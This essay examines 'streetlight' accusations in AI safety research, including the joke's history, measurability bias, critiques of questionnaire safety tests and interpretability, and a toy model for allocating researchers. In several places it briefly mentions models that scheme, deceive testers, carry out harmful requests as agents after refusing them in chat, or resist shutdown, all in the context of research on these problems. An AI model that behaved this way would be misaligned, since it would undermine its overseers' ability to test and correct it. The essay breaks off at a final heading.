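# Streetlight accusations and disagreements about where AI risk lies

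## What it means to call a research area a streetlight

A streetlight accusation is the charge that people work on a problem because it is easy to study, although what matters lies elsewhere. In AI safety, the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, researchers make this charge against particular experiments, benchmarks, whole subfields and occasionally most of the field. The charge is about what people choose to study, so someone can make it while granting that the work is competent and the researchers are honest.

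### The joke and its history

The name comes from a joke in which a policeman finds a drunk searching for his keys under a streetlight and helps him look. After a while the policeman asks whether he is sure he dropped them there. The drunk says he dropped them in the park but is looking under the streetlight because the light is better.

Earlier tellings had no drunk. *Joke* (O'Toole, 2013), a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, cites a version in the *Boston Herald* of 24 May 1924, in which a man gropes around Copley Square at midnight for a two-dollar bill he lost on Atlantic Avenue. Another message in the thread quotes a 1932 version about a Mr Snoop and a five-dollar bill, and one from a 1945 joke dictionary that has the drunk, the policeman and the lamppost. In a similar story, Nasreddin, a folk figure whom several countries claim, loses a ring in a dark room and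 looks for it in the courtyard.

In a 1964 book on research in the behavioural sciences, the philosopher Abraham Kaplan used the streetlight story as a methodological warning. He called the mistake "the principle of the drunkard's search" and thought it spoiled a good deal of work in those sciences. He also criticised his fellow philosophers for refining their tidy reconstructions of scientific reasoning when they should have asked whether these helped explain how scientists actually reason.

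The phrase "streetlight effect" comes from David Freedman, who used it in a 2010 book and in *Why Scientific Studies Are So Often Wrong*, a Discover article drawn from the book. His main example is a class of drugs that cardiologists prescribed in the 1980s to steady the heartbeat, because they knew that heart-attack patients with steady heartbeats survived more often. By Freedman's account, the drugs did this but also killed about 56,000 patients a year, which doctors realised only in the early 1990s because they had been tracking heartbeats rather than deaths. Freedman adds that scientists often have little choice, since the thing they care about may be impossible to measure cleanly. Noam Chomsky used the same joke without reproach, to say that scientists look where the light is because they cannot look anywhere else.

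### What the drunk knows

The joke depends on the drunk knowing that he lost his keys in the park, because a man who has no idea where his keys are does well to start where he can see. The cardiologists did not know at first whether they were looking in the right place, but they could find out by counting deaths. AI safety researchers can't yet do the same, because the gravest harms they argue about have not happened and some of the systems that might cause them do not exist. Anyone who calls a piece of AI safety research a streetlight therefore has to say where the danger lies instead, and that answer depends on a view of AI risk that other people may not hold.

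In Freedman's version, the drunk doesn't know where he dropped his wallet but thinks it was more likely across the street. That is closer to a researcher's position, and it changes where he should look first. Suppose (the numbers are invented) there is a 30 percent chance that the wallet is under the lamp and a 70 percent chance that it is across the street. If he searches the right place for an hour, he has a 90 percent chance of finding the wallet in the light and a 10 percent chance in the dark. An hour under the lamp therefore succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and an hour across the street with probability 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. He should start under the lamp, even though he thinks the wallet is probably across the street.

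If he finds nothing, the chance that the wallet is under the lamp drops to 0.03/0.73, or about 4 percent. A second hour in the light would then succeed with a probability of about 0.04, against about 0.10 for an hour in the dark. Economists have a variant of the joke in which a man has already searched the bright patches of a car park twice and is still there, though he no longer has a good reason to be.

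### Terms

A *threat model* is an account of which AI systems would cause serious harm, by what route, and with what warning. In one example, a company gives an AI system control of its computers. The system behaves well in every test while working toward an aim of its own, and the first failure anyone notices is too large to undo.

*Allocation* is how a field's people and money are divided among research areas. *Whose Safety?* (2026) gives a rough picture of it by counting 2,182 safety papers published between 2020 and 2025. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, accounts for 34.9 percent of them. Red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses, accounts for 19.3 percent, and training methods meant to make models behave as people want account for 18.2 percent. About 1 percent of the papers study people. Papers are easy to count, but they are only a proxy for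 people and money.

*Importance* is the share of total risk that a problem accounts for. Someone who believes that half the risk from AI comes from its help with biological weapons gives that problem an importance of 50 percent, whether or not anyone knows what to do about it.

*Tractability* is how much a given amount of extra work would reduce the risk from a problem. A problem can be easy to work on without being tractable. Ten more researchers might find hundreds of new prompts that trick a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions, but this would reduce the risk only to the extent that it led to models that are harder to trick. In the lost wallet example, the 30 and 70 percent correspond to importance and the 90 and 10 percent to tractability.

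A field has a *measurability bias* when it favors work with quick, checkable results more than the work's importance and tractability justify. For example, two problems might carry equal risk, and another year of effort might make equal progress on each, but one produces a benchmark score every month while the other produces no results until the end of the year. If nine in ten researchers choose the first problem, the field has a measurability bias. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) points out that some interpretability research suits universities because it does not need the largest models and lends itself to publication. Those are ordinary reasons for an academic to choose it, and they amount to a bias only if interpretability ends up with more people than the risk it addresses and its prospects of success warrant.

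Many streetlight accusations also depend on a distinction between two styles of work. One is *current-model research*, which is experimental safety work on existing AI systems. A researcher takes a language model like those behind commercial chatbots, alters its training, instructions or internals, and measures what changes. Results can arrive within weeks, and other people can check them. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team at Google DeepMind, Nanda describes a deliberate move toward this style. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks but now prefers proxy tasks on today's models. These tasks have testable outcomes and stand in for safety problems that nobody can yet test directly.

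*Foundational research*, often called agent foundations, uses mathematics and philosophy to study agency and alignment, the agreement between what an AI system pursues and what people want. This theoretical work does not depend on today's systems. One of its standing problems is corrigibility, the question of whether anyone can specify an agent that pursues a goal but still lets people switch it off or change that goal, even though being switched off would stop it from reaching the goal. A good answer might be a definition or a theorem, and it should hold for machines that nobody has built. Experiments on a present-day chatbot would not settle the question, and it may take years to tell whether an approach was worth pursuing.

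### The accusation in use

The philosopher Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum makes the charge in the title of his talk, *The Streetlight Effect in AI Safety Assessments*. He criticizes the use of questionnaires. Many safety tests describe a situation to a language model in a few sentences and ask what it would do or which action is right. In one widely cited test, the model is a babysitter and has to judge two actions, one of which exposes the child to something lethal. Researchers then combine the answers into a score for safety or ethics. According to the talk's abstract, such tests miss AI agents, which can act and therefore pose much greater risks.

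Hellrigel-Holderbaum and the engineer Edward James Young give the full argument in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026). They start from a requirement that psychologists impose on their own questionnaires. A test of extraversion is useful only if people who score high on it behave like extraverts outside the test. A language model's answers meet this requirement only if they carry over from the described situations to the real ones in which people use the model, and from the bare model to an agent. An agent is the same model inside a *scaffold*, software that feeds it information, keeps a memory for it and turns its text into actions.

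The paper focuses on the scaffold and finds four differences between answering a questionnaire and acting as an agent. A questionnaire states the morally relevant fact in a short paragraph, whereas an agent has to find it among emails, chat messages and files. A questionnaire usually offers a few ready-made answers, while an agent may be able to do anything a person can do with a keyboard and mouse. An agent also acts over many steps and responds to what happens. Finally, the scaffold changes how the model reasons by prompting it to plan and letting it remember.

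The most direct evidence Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite comes from experiments in which models refused harmful requests in conversation but carried out the same requests as agents. In another experiment, standard safety training corrected a misaligned model's behaviour in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Other evidence is weaker. A model with tools scored 27.3 percent on a set of questions about dates, while a similar model without tools scored 3.9 percent, but this is a difference in ability, and the dispute is about inclination. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their case is preliminary and the question remains open. Others support their narrower point that test conditions differ from real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this difference among the known limits of benchmarks, and Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety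 Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and called for a map of what such tests can and cannot measure.

The claim that agents are the most dangerous way to use a language model makes this a streetlight accusation as well as a warning about test design. A reader who worries mainly about what chatbots tell lonely or gullible people has less reason to care about the scaffold, but could still doubt whether answers to a questionnaire predict what a model says in a long conversation. The paper suggests in passing that researchers probably use questionnaires because they are practical to run.

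Others have made the same charge against interpretability. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour by the computations inside it. A 2024 review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, criticises researchers for testing many of their techniques mainly on small toy models and relying on a few convincing examples as evidence. The review calls this "streetlight interpretability", a label it credits to Stephen Casper, because researchers then study AI systems only under the conditions in which the systems are easiest to interpret. The difficulty has persisted beyond toy models. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), most current methods for tracing a computation explain how a model produced a single token (a word or piece of a word), and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to explain.

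These critics want interpretability researchers to take on harder cases, but they don't necessarily want the field to do less interpretability. John Wentworth goes much further in his 2024 post *The Field of AI Alignment* and accuses most of the field of streetlighting.

### Three other complaints

People who call an area a streetlight often dislike it for other reasons too, and those reasons call for different evidence.

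Research can fail to answer its own question without being a streetlight. Tests for scheming, in which a model deceives people to pursue a hidden aim, have been criticised for this kind of failure. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the Oxford doctoral researcher Harry Mayne objects that scheming requires intent, so the model has to act of its own volition. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds that many evaluations never clearly define the property they claim to measure. It also cites a comparison with the ape-language studies of the 1970s as a warning against reading human-like strategy into a machine's behaviour without proper controls. Someone could accept all of these criticisms and still hold that scheming is the worst danger there is. The criticisms call for better experiments on scheming, whereas a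 streetlight accusation calls for research on something else.

The two complaints are easy to confuse. The abstract for another version of the questionnaire talk, Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Assessing Harm in AI Agents*, describes most current methods as "of doubtful quality". The paper separates the complaints more carefully, noting in a footnote that many questionnaires have badly written scenarios but setting that problem aside because well-written ones would face the same objection.

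Research can also be criticized as harmful, which is different from calling it a streetlight, since a streetlight may do no harm beyond using up time and money. The post *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* argues that having outside bodies test new AI systems before release is harmful because it has ended up helping the companies that build them. That could be true even if the testers look in exactly the right place. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* accordingly gives funders separate questions to ask about how promising a line of research is and whether it might do harm.

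Finally, people may do or use safety work for show. This is usually called *safetywashing*, which means presenting something as evidence of safety when it isn't. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard format for reporting test results, names this as a risk of its own proposal, because a developer could pass off a high score for complete paperwork as proof of rigorous testing. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* reports that scores on many widely used safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability. A company could therefore describe a more capable model as a safer one. A charge of safetywashing questions someone's honesty, which a streetlight accusation does not, since the drunk in the story is sincerely looking for his keys.

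Suppose two researchers have read the paper on questionnaires and accept every experiment in it. They agree that questionnaires are cheap to run, that agents often behave differently from the models inside them, and that the people who write the tests are sincere and mostly competent. Yet one calls the whole area a streetlight, while the other calls it a reasonable place to start. What are two people disagreeing about when they disagree over whether an area is a streetlight?

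## The separate claims inside the accusation

They could be disagreeing about any of several claims. When someone calls a research area a streetlight, the argument usually runs like this, with A as the area in the light and B as the one in the dark:

1. A large share of the field's people and money goes to A.
2. Progress on A is easier to measure than progress on B.
3. A gets this share because it is easier to measure, and not because people judged it more important.
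4. More of the risk from AI lies in B than in A.
5. Extra work on B would reduce risk more than extra work on A, even after counting whatever work on A contributes to B.

If all five are true, the field has misallocated its effort. In the dispute over questionnaires, A gives questionnaires to language models and B tests agents. One researcher may think agents carry most of the risk, while the other worries more about what chatbots tell people. Or both may think agents are the greater danger but disagree about whether anyone knows how to test them well enough for another year of work to help.

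People who make the streetlight accusation rarely defend every claim in it. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth assumes that most of the field is streetlighting, because arguing this for each line of research would take hundreds of pages. He refers readers to other posts for those arguments and uses this post to discuss how researchers end up doing the wrong work and whom to recruit instead.

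### What researchers do and why

People can find out where the effort goes without taking a view about AI risk, by counting papers, staff or grants. *Whose Safety?* put about a third of safety papers in interpretability. Such counts depend on how people sort the work. A project that looks inside a model for signs of lying could count as interpretability or as deception research, and a few hundred such decisions could change which area looks crowded.

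Researchers could also study ease of measurement by comparing how long people in each area wait for a result, and how often independent reviewers agree that a result is a success. Someone who tries to trick a chatbot into giving forbidden instructions knows within minutes whether the trick worked, while a theorist working on corrigibility may wait years to learn whether an idea works.

Finding out why people chose their topics is harder. Wentworth's main explanation is that people who take on hard problems have nothing to show and drop out, while people with easier problems get results and keep their funding. Career histories and grant records could support or undermine this. He also blames recruitment through the student clubs of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He says these clubs bring in ordinary science undergraduates who lack the skill for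 the hardest problems. A later reviewer of the post objected that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of the people at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. People who disagree about AI risk could still settle that question by checking the programme's records.

### Where the danger lies and what more work would do

Researchers' reasons for studying jailbreaks, the tricks that get chatbots to break their rules, are not evidence about whether jailbreaks matter, even if a survey showed that every one of them chose the topic for its quick results. Someone who claims that more of the risk comes from models with hidden aims needs a threat model, an account of how those models would cause harm. Experiments in which models deceive their testers and records of people trying to misuse chatbots are both relevant evidence, but neither settles how much harm to expect from systems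 that nobody has built.

The claim about extra work also depends on a threat model and an estimate of how much progress is possible. A man can be right to start searching under the lamp even if his wallet is probably across the street. Similarly, someone can agree with Wentworth about where the danger lies and still reject his conclusion.

It also matters who would do the extra work. Wentworth imagines a newcomer who spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when it could fool the people checking. She correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and leaves. Ten more people like her would get nowhere too. Wentworth thinks the hard problems require roughly the ability of a postdoctoral physicist, so he wants to recruit different people. On his account, then, the field could have the wrong priorities even though most of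 its current members would achieve nothing by switching to the hard problems.

The conclusion that effort is misallocated depends on these claims about danger and extra work, not on anyone's motives. Suppose everyone working on jailbreaks chose the topic after carefully comparing the risks, but the comparison was mistaken, and hidden aims are both more dangerous and a better topic for the next researcher to study. The field would still have too many people working on jailbreaks and too few working on hidden aims.

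The claim about extra work would be enough by itself to show that someone should move. A field might have so many people working on its most serious problem that the next recruit would do more good on a lesser one. But an accuser who makes only this claim is complaining about overcrowding. To call the crowded area a streetlight, they must also believe that more of the danger lies elsewhere.

### Bias without misallocation, and the reverse

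Wentworth separates why people choose a problem from whether it is the right one. If his explanation is right, people will gather around easy problems whether or not those problems matter, but he adds that "it's totally possible that the easy things are the right things to focus on". A researcher who would have chosen the measurable area whatever its merits shows a measurability bias, even if that area happens to be the right one. Each of the invented examples below assumes an answer about where the danger lies.

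| | Allocation right | Allocation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Bias present** | Researchers test chatbots for jailbreaks because a score arrives every week. The main danger turns out to be terrorists using chatbots, and the tests lead to stronger safeguards. | Researchers give chatbots ethics questionnaires because these are cheap. The main danger turns out to come from agents, and the answers do not predict what agents do. |
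| **Bias absent** | An interpretability team compares its long-term project with a search for hidden aims in current models and decides to switch. The search later catches a dangerous model. | Theorists spend ten years on corrigibility because they expect future AI to resemble an idealised agent. It does not, and their theorems do not apply to it. |

These cases call for different remedies. If funders stopped rewarding weekly scores, researchers might give up the questionnaires, but they might also give up the jailbreak tests that were preventing attacks. New incentives would do little for the theorists, who were already ignoring the easy rewards and had misjudged what future AI would be like. One commenter on Wentworth's post guessed that the field has lost about as much to people persisting with doomed or irrelevant projects as to streetlighting.

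### Whether easy work helps with the hard problem

Work on easier problems may also help with harder ones, and the claim about extra work must account for this. According to *Focus on the Hardest Part First*, a post of advice to alignment researchers, a plan that needs solutions to several problems fails if even one stays unsolved, and the effort spent on the easier ones is wasted. The post allows for starting with an easier problem if this would help with the hard one or show whether the hard one is solvable. Two researchers could therefore run the same experiment, one as a step toward the hard problem and the other to avoid it.

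This argument depends on the plan being all or nothing. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that safety requires solving both an easy problem and a hard one, and that the chances of solving them are 50 percent and 5 percent. If the two are independent, the chance of solving both is 0.5 × 0.05, or 2.5 percent. A year's work on the easy problem would raise the chance of solving it to 90 percent, and the chance of solving both to 4.5 percent. A year's work on the hard problem would raise the chance of solving it only to 10 percent, but would raise the chance of solving both to 5 percent, so the hard problem is the slightly better choice.

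Now suppose that each solution alone would remove half the risk. On average, the year on the easy problem would remove 20 percent of the risk and the year on the hard problem 2.5 percent, so the easy problem is the better choice by a factor of eight.

A commenter on *Focus on the Hardest Part First* thought most projects were closer to this second case. His example was a company whose app matches parents with childcare. The company has to balance supply with demand, vet the providers, and keep everyone's calendar available and up to date at all times. The calendar is the hardest part, because no database spread over many devices can guarantee both during a network failure. But such failures are rare and a few double bookings are tolerable, so he thought the company should work on the other two problems.

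The post's author replied that a company can make money without really solving any of these problems, but an AI system built when people had solved only 90 percent of alignment would still be almost wholly unaligned and would kill them. The commenter suggested that the crux of their disagreement might be whether a single self-improving AI would take control of everything. Someone who expects that has reason to treat alignment as all or nothing, while someone who expects many AI systems, none able to dominate the others, can more easily see value in partial solutions.

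### Gao's analogy with language models

Leo Gao, an AI researcher, raised a related objection in the comments under Wentworth's post. He was sympathetic to the view that most *prosaic alignment* (attempts to align AI built with roughly today's methods) is streetlighting. But he disagreed with Wentworth's conclusion that the whole field had gone wrong, and he compared Wentworth's position with an older one about language models.

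Gao wrote in 2024 that many established researchers in language processing and computer vision had for years dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matchers. They thought the networks learned the syntax of a language but none of its meaning, so building bigger ones was no progress toward real understanding. Gao granted that this had been a reasonable belief. Networks still often failed at basic reasoning, and making them bigger was not enough by itself. But they had turned out to be major progress, and the more direct approaches to general intelligence had done no better. The critics had wrongly inferred that because the networks fell short of understanding, work on them could not help achieve it.

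The analogy is good evidence that experts can mistake useful work for a distraction. It is weaker evidence that any particular safety project is useful, because Gao chose an example he already knew had succeeded. He estimates that at least 90 percent of the papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, contribute nothing to general AI. People who built language models could also check their progress by watching a model's errors in predicting text fall as it grew, and by reading what it wrote. A researcher who makes a chatbot harder to jailbreak has no comparable way to check whether this will help with a system much smarter than its makers.

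The same gap weakens a bolder forecast in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*. According to that post, nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, often through crude hacks and intuition, and alignment will probably come the same way. The forecast may be right, but those hacks survived because people could quickly see that they worked.

Wentworth partly accepted that progress on a hard problem need not look like a direct attack on it. But he replied that work on one part of alignment should still be relevant once somebody has solved the rest, even though solving the rest will change the situation unpredictably. For example, a filter trained on one chatbot's harmful answers would fail this test if later systems caused harm without giving harmful answers. Wentworth thought that prosaic alignment as a whole failed the test and was making no progress on the hard problems,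 even indirectly.

He also said that every field has plenty of bad work, and that the real trouble in this one was that the bad work was the most influential. Gao answered that influence had been a poor guide to good work on language models too. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, and almost nobody noticed the paper on scaling laws, which described how models improve as they grow.

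Gao offered interpretability as a candidate for work that would stay relevant. He recalled that when GPT-2 drew attention for writing an article about unicorns, nobody could tell whether this was a first step toward general AI or an amusement that people would soon forget. He thought interpretability was similarly uncertain and could turn out to be either the thing that works or a dead end.

Wentworth largely agreed. He had not been counting interpretability as prosaic alignment. He thought 90 percent of interpretability work was bad, usually because of streetlighting, but said interpretability might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time as it seems to have.

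Gao then named four more areas that he considered plausibly good:

- training models to show a failure such as deception, so that researchers can study it
- finding out when the things a network learns carry over to new situations
- building reward models, which score another model's output during training, that stay accurate when the other model is trying hard to get a high score
- helping people supervise AI on work that they could not judge unaided.

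Wentworth called all four basically useless for aligning AI much smarter than people, even as a way to get AI to do the alignment research. He made an exception for singular learning theory, a mathematical approach he thought was heading in a useful direction. Another commenter found it hard to understand why he dismissed supervision, because anyone who hands alignment research to AI will need some way to oversee it.

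By this point both men agreed that a lot of alignment research is streetlighting, but they still disagreed about whether findings from current models would help with much smarter ones.

### A word that both describes and condemns

Wentworth notes that many of the researchers he criticises have some reason why searching under the streetlight is right for them. In that remark, "streetlight" means only a place where searching is easy. The later reviewer of his post wrote that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability". The reviewer was using the word as an accusation, which doesn't apply to researchers whose priorities are correct.

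Philosophers call a word *thick* if using it correctly involves both a description and a judgement. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, give "athlete" as a likely example. They discuss a sports radio argument over whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the century's greatest athletes. Everyone knew how fast the horse was and what he had won, but in that setting, calling him an athlete also meant praising him.

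"Streetlight" works similarly, except that it usually expresses blame. This makes it easy for a speaker to prove the description and have listeners accept the judgement too. Suppose a survey finds that most safety researchers chose their topics for the quick results, and someone reports that most of the field is streetlighting. Readers will take this to mean that most of the field is wasting its time, although the survey did not cover where the danger lies or what other work would achieve.

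Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), offers a way to tell whether people are arguing about more than a word. He calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. His opening example comes from the philosopher William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, always facing him from the other side. Everyone agrees on where the man and the squirrel are, but not on whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means passing in front of it, to one side, behind it and to the other side.

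Chalmers's test is to ban the disputed word and see whether the parties can still find something to disagree about. This disagreement must be part of the original dispute, which roughly means that settling it either way would also settle the original. If they find no such disagreement, the dispute was probably verbal. He allows an exception for very basic words such as "good", because a language might have no other words to state the disagreement.

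Suppose the two researchers arguing about questionnaires stop saying "streetlight". One says that a grant for testing agents would reduce risk more than a grant for writing better questionnaires, and the other denies it. They have a real disagreement and can now argue about it directly. Another pair might agree about the risks, what each grant would achieve and why questionnaires became popular, but use "streetlight" differently. One applies it to any area that people chose for convenience, and the other only to areas that get too much effort. Their dispute is merely verbal, and Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, says the right response to such a dispute would be to declare it over.

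Many disputes are partly verbal, and for these Chalmers suggests splitting the disputed word into separate terms for its different meanings. Let a streetlight₁ be an area that people chose because its results come easily, and a streetlight₂ be an area that gets more effort than it should. Two people might agree that jailbreak testing is a streetlight₁ but disagree about whether it is a streetlight₂. They might also both call it a streetlight but mean different things, and discover that they disagree only when they have to divide a budget.

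Even a verbal dispute can have consequences. Chalmers points out that whether a community counts an act as "torture" or "terrorism" can greatly change its attitude to the act, so how to use these words is a serious practical question. Plunkett and Sundell build a theory on such disputes, which they call *metalinguistic negotiations*. In these, people argue about how they ought to use a word by using it in competing ways. For example, two cooks who have tasted the same chilli may agree completely about how it tastes but argue about whether it is "spicy". If they decide to call it spicy, they will probably stop adding spice, so each has a reason to press for one use of the word.

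An argument over whether jailbreak testing is a streetlight could be a metalinguistic negotiation, a dispute about how a word should be used. If the label is accepted, students may avoid the area and funders may support other work, so people who agree on all the facts about jailbreak testing could still have reasons to argue over the word. They may also mean different things by it, however serious the argument is. Plunkett and Sundell argue in *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation* that genuine disagreement is not enough to establish that people share a meaning.

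Marques objects in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for genuine disputes about value. Disputes over streetlight accusations give her some support. Two funders could agree to stop using the word "streetlight" and still disagree about a grant, because one expects most of the harm to come from agents and the other from chatbots.

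## One allocation judged under different threat models

When two funders expect different harms, one can think a field's division of effort is ideal while the other thinks it loses nearly half of what the field could achieve. A small model shows how this can happen, using invented numbers that are not estimates of the real field.

### The model

A field has 100 researchers. Of these, x do measurable work, such as testing chatbots for jailbreaks, and the other y = 100 − x do hard-to-measure work, such as the theory of corrigibility. With probability p, the danger from AI is of a kind that shows up early, while people can still notice failures and fix them, and only measurable work helps. Otherwise the danger stays hidden until it is too late, and only hard-to-measure work helps. The value of the field's work is

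value = p·a·√x + (1 − p)·b·√y

Here p and 1 − p are the importance of the two dangers, and a and b are the tractability of the work on each. The square roots represent diminishing returns, so four times as many people get twice as much done.

To find the best split, compare what one more researcher would add in each area. On measurable work it is about p·a/(2√x), and on hard-to-measure work about (1 − p)·b/(2√y). As long as one of these is larger, moving someone into that area raises the total, so at the best split they are equal. Rearranging gives

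x/y = (pa/((1 − p)b))²

Because the ratio p/(1 − p) is squared, the best split changes quickly with p. If the two areas are equally tractable, the best split is 50/50 at p = 0.5 and 90/10 at p = 0.75, where the squared ratio is 3², or 9.

### Judging a 90/10 split

Suppose the field has put 90 people on measurable work and 10 on the rest. If a = b, people with different values of p would judge this allocation as follows.

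| Probability that the danger shows up early (p) | Best split | Share of the attainable value that 90/10 yields |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99/1 | 98% |
| 0.75 | 90/10 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50/50 | 89% |
| 0.2 | 6/94 | 54% |
| 0.05 | under 1/over 99 | 37% |

At p = 0.2, the best ratio is (0.2/0.8)², or 1 to 16, which puts about 6 people on measurable work and 94 on the rest. With a and b both set to 1, that split is worth about 8.25. The 90/10 split is worth 0.2 × 9.49 + 0.8 × 3.16, or about 4.43, which is 54 percent as much. Someone who holds this view would also think that, if the split is now 90/10, the next recruit could do twelve times as much good on hard-to-measure work as on measurable work.

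A colleague who agreed about everything else but put p at 0.75 would think the current split is right. Real researchers hold views at least this far apart. Smaller differences matter much less. Someone with p = 0.9 would want a 99/1 split but would lose only 2 percent of the attainable value by keeping the current one.

The split is also weak evidence of why people chose it. It is optimal for p = 0.75 when the areas are equally tractable, for p = 0.5 if measurable work is three times as tractable, and for p = 0.25 if it is nine times as tractable. In the last case, a funder thinks the danger is three times as likely to be hidden as to show up early, but still puts nine researchers in ten on the early kind because that work is so much more tractable, which is also why the man with the lost wallet started under the lamp.

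A measurability bias could produce the same figures. Suppose p = 0.5 and a = b, so that the best split is 50/50, but 40 of the people who should be doing hard-to-measure work have switched to easier-to-measure work because they wanted quick results. The field then achieves 6.32 instead of 7.07, a loss of about 11 percent. Someone who only counted staff could not distinguish this field from one that had assessed the risks correctly. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as what researchers do when funders stop rewarding quick results.

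### Neglectedness

A problem is *neglected* if few people work on it and little money goes to it. Because of diminishing returns, even someone who thinks a neglected problem is less important has a reason to shift effort toward it. Suppose p = 0.75 and a = b, but the field has split 99/1. The next researcher would then do about 3.3 times as much good on hard-to-measure work, although the danger it addresses is only a third as likely as the other.

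Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) gives a reason to expect this kind of neglect. Dai calls a problem *legible* if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it, which makes them unlikely to deploy a system until the problem is solved. He argues that problems obscure to them are probably obscure to researchers and funders too, and so get too little research and funding.

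A commenter replied that many entries on any list of neglected problems have probably "been neglected for good reason". In the model, this would mean b is small. In the 99/1 field, if hard-to-measure work were only a quarter as tractable, the next researcher would do slightly more good in the crowded area. Neglect is therefore a reason to look at a problem, but someone still has to check whether people overlooked it or tried and got nowhere.

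A funder also has to count people they do not pay. Suppose again that p = 0.75 and a = b, but that AI companies employ 400 people on measurable work whatever the funder does. The ideal ratio of measurable to hard-to-measure work is still nine to one, but it now applies to all 500 people, so the funder should split their own 100 evenly between the two. If the companies employ 900, all 100 should do hard-to-measure work.

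### Wentworth's argument from trial and error

Wentworth goes further in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). He starts from the usual method of engineering, in which people try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. His argument has three steps:

1. If trial and error can handle alignment, people will probably survive.
2. So the worlds in which AI kills everyone are mostly worlds in which trial and error fails.
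3. So anyone who wants to reduce the risk of extinction should mostly work on the worlds in which it fails.

Commenters found exceptions to the first step of Wentworth's argument. An AI could be perfectly aligned with an owner who wants to kill people. Even a sound method of trial and error might need more attempts than anyone gets before an irreversible catastrophe, a point Wentworth accepted. But he claims only that survival is probable, and he can count a method that runs out of time as one that failed.

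The second step is persuasive even to someone who expects trial and error to work. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that trial and error works in 75 percent of possible futures. Suppose also that AI kills everyone in 4 percent of those futures and in half of the rest. The total risk is 0.75 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.5, or 15.5 percent. About four fifths of it comes from the quarter of futures in which trial and error fails.

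Wentworth gives several reasons why it might fail, two of which were already familiar in the field. An AI system might become much more capable so suddenly that its design has to be right the first time, or it might behave well in tests to deceive the people running them. He spends more time on ordinary failures. Someone might ask an AI system for a cheap fusion generator, get one that works, publish the plans and never think to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and no laboratory test of an engine would have revealed harm that took decades to appear.

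He also thinks some measurable work makes hidden problems worse. His example is a software executive who rewards developers when fewer error messages reach a dashboard. The developers then make the software fail silently. Wentworth says reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate an AI's answers and developers train it to earn higher ratings, works the same way. It fixes some faults but also rewards answers whose faults the raters miss. If he is right, putting another researcher on RLHF would lower the field's chances against a hidden danger, whereas in the model it would leave them unchanged.

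The first two steps do not fully support the third. Even if most of the risk lies where trial and error fails, researchers may not know how to reduce it there. One commenter raised this objection and added that most technical progress comes from trial and error, so work without it is likely to be less effective. In the model, b would then be small. Wentworth answered that a main approach is to make hidden problems visible enough for people to iterate on them, which is why he values interpretability. On that view, some hard-to-measure work is meant to help researchers measure the results of other work.

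Another critic asked why RLHF should not be one of the techniques by which trial and error succeeds. Wentworth replied that it might be, but that companies would develop such techniques anyway, because customers complain about faults, engineers file bug reports and companies hire testers without any help from alignment researchers. He concluded that extra work on easily visible problems would add almost nothing, even if solving those problems were enough.

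This claim changes the model more than a low value of p does. Suppose companies will make sure that a total of M people do measurable work, and cut their own staff by one for every researcher whom the field supplies. The value is then

value = p·a·√M + (1 − p)·b·√y

The first term no longer depends on how the field divides its people, as long as it supplies no more than M. The best split is 0/100 for every p below 1, so even someone who thought 90/10 ideal at p = 0.75 should now want everyone to switch. This part of Wentworth's argument does not require his belief that trial and error will almost certainly fail to align a highly capable AI.

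### Futures in the middle

The critic also objected that the success of trial and error is a matter of degree, since alignment might be easy, very hard or anything in between. In some of the middle cases, RLHF might work only because safety researchers developed it well beyond what companies needed. Wentworth agreed that he was assuming such cases are rare enough to ignore. He thought it would be a strange coincidence if ordinary commercial work fell short and a little extra research made up exactly the difference.

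*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a reply to Wentworth's post, gives a reason to take the middle more seriously. It considers whether developers could use careful testing to make a fairly powerful AI fully corrigible if it already behaves corrigibly in familiar situations. The developers in this scenario have strict security, specialists who examine the AI's internals and a cautious person in charge. The post gives them a 75 percent chance of getting past sudden jumps in ability, 50 percent for deception and 30 percent for confusion about what corrigibility is, or about 11 percent for getting past all three.

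The 11 percent is a guess, which the post describes as thinking out loud, and it depends on treating the three dangers as independent. The post also calls any attempt to build a corrigible superintelligence reckless. Still, in a future where only this much care succeeds, ordinary bug reports would not have been enough. If such futures are as likely as the post suggests, extra measurable work would add something that companies would not do by default.

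### Whether companies would do the work anyway

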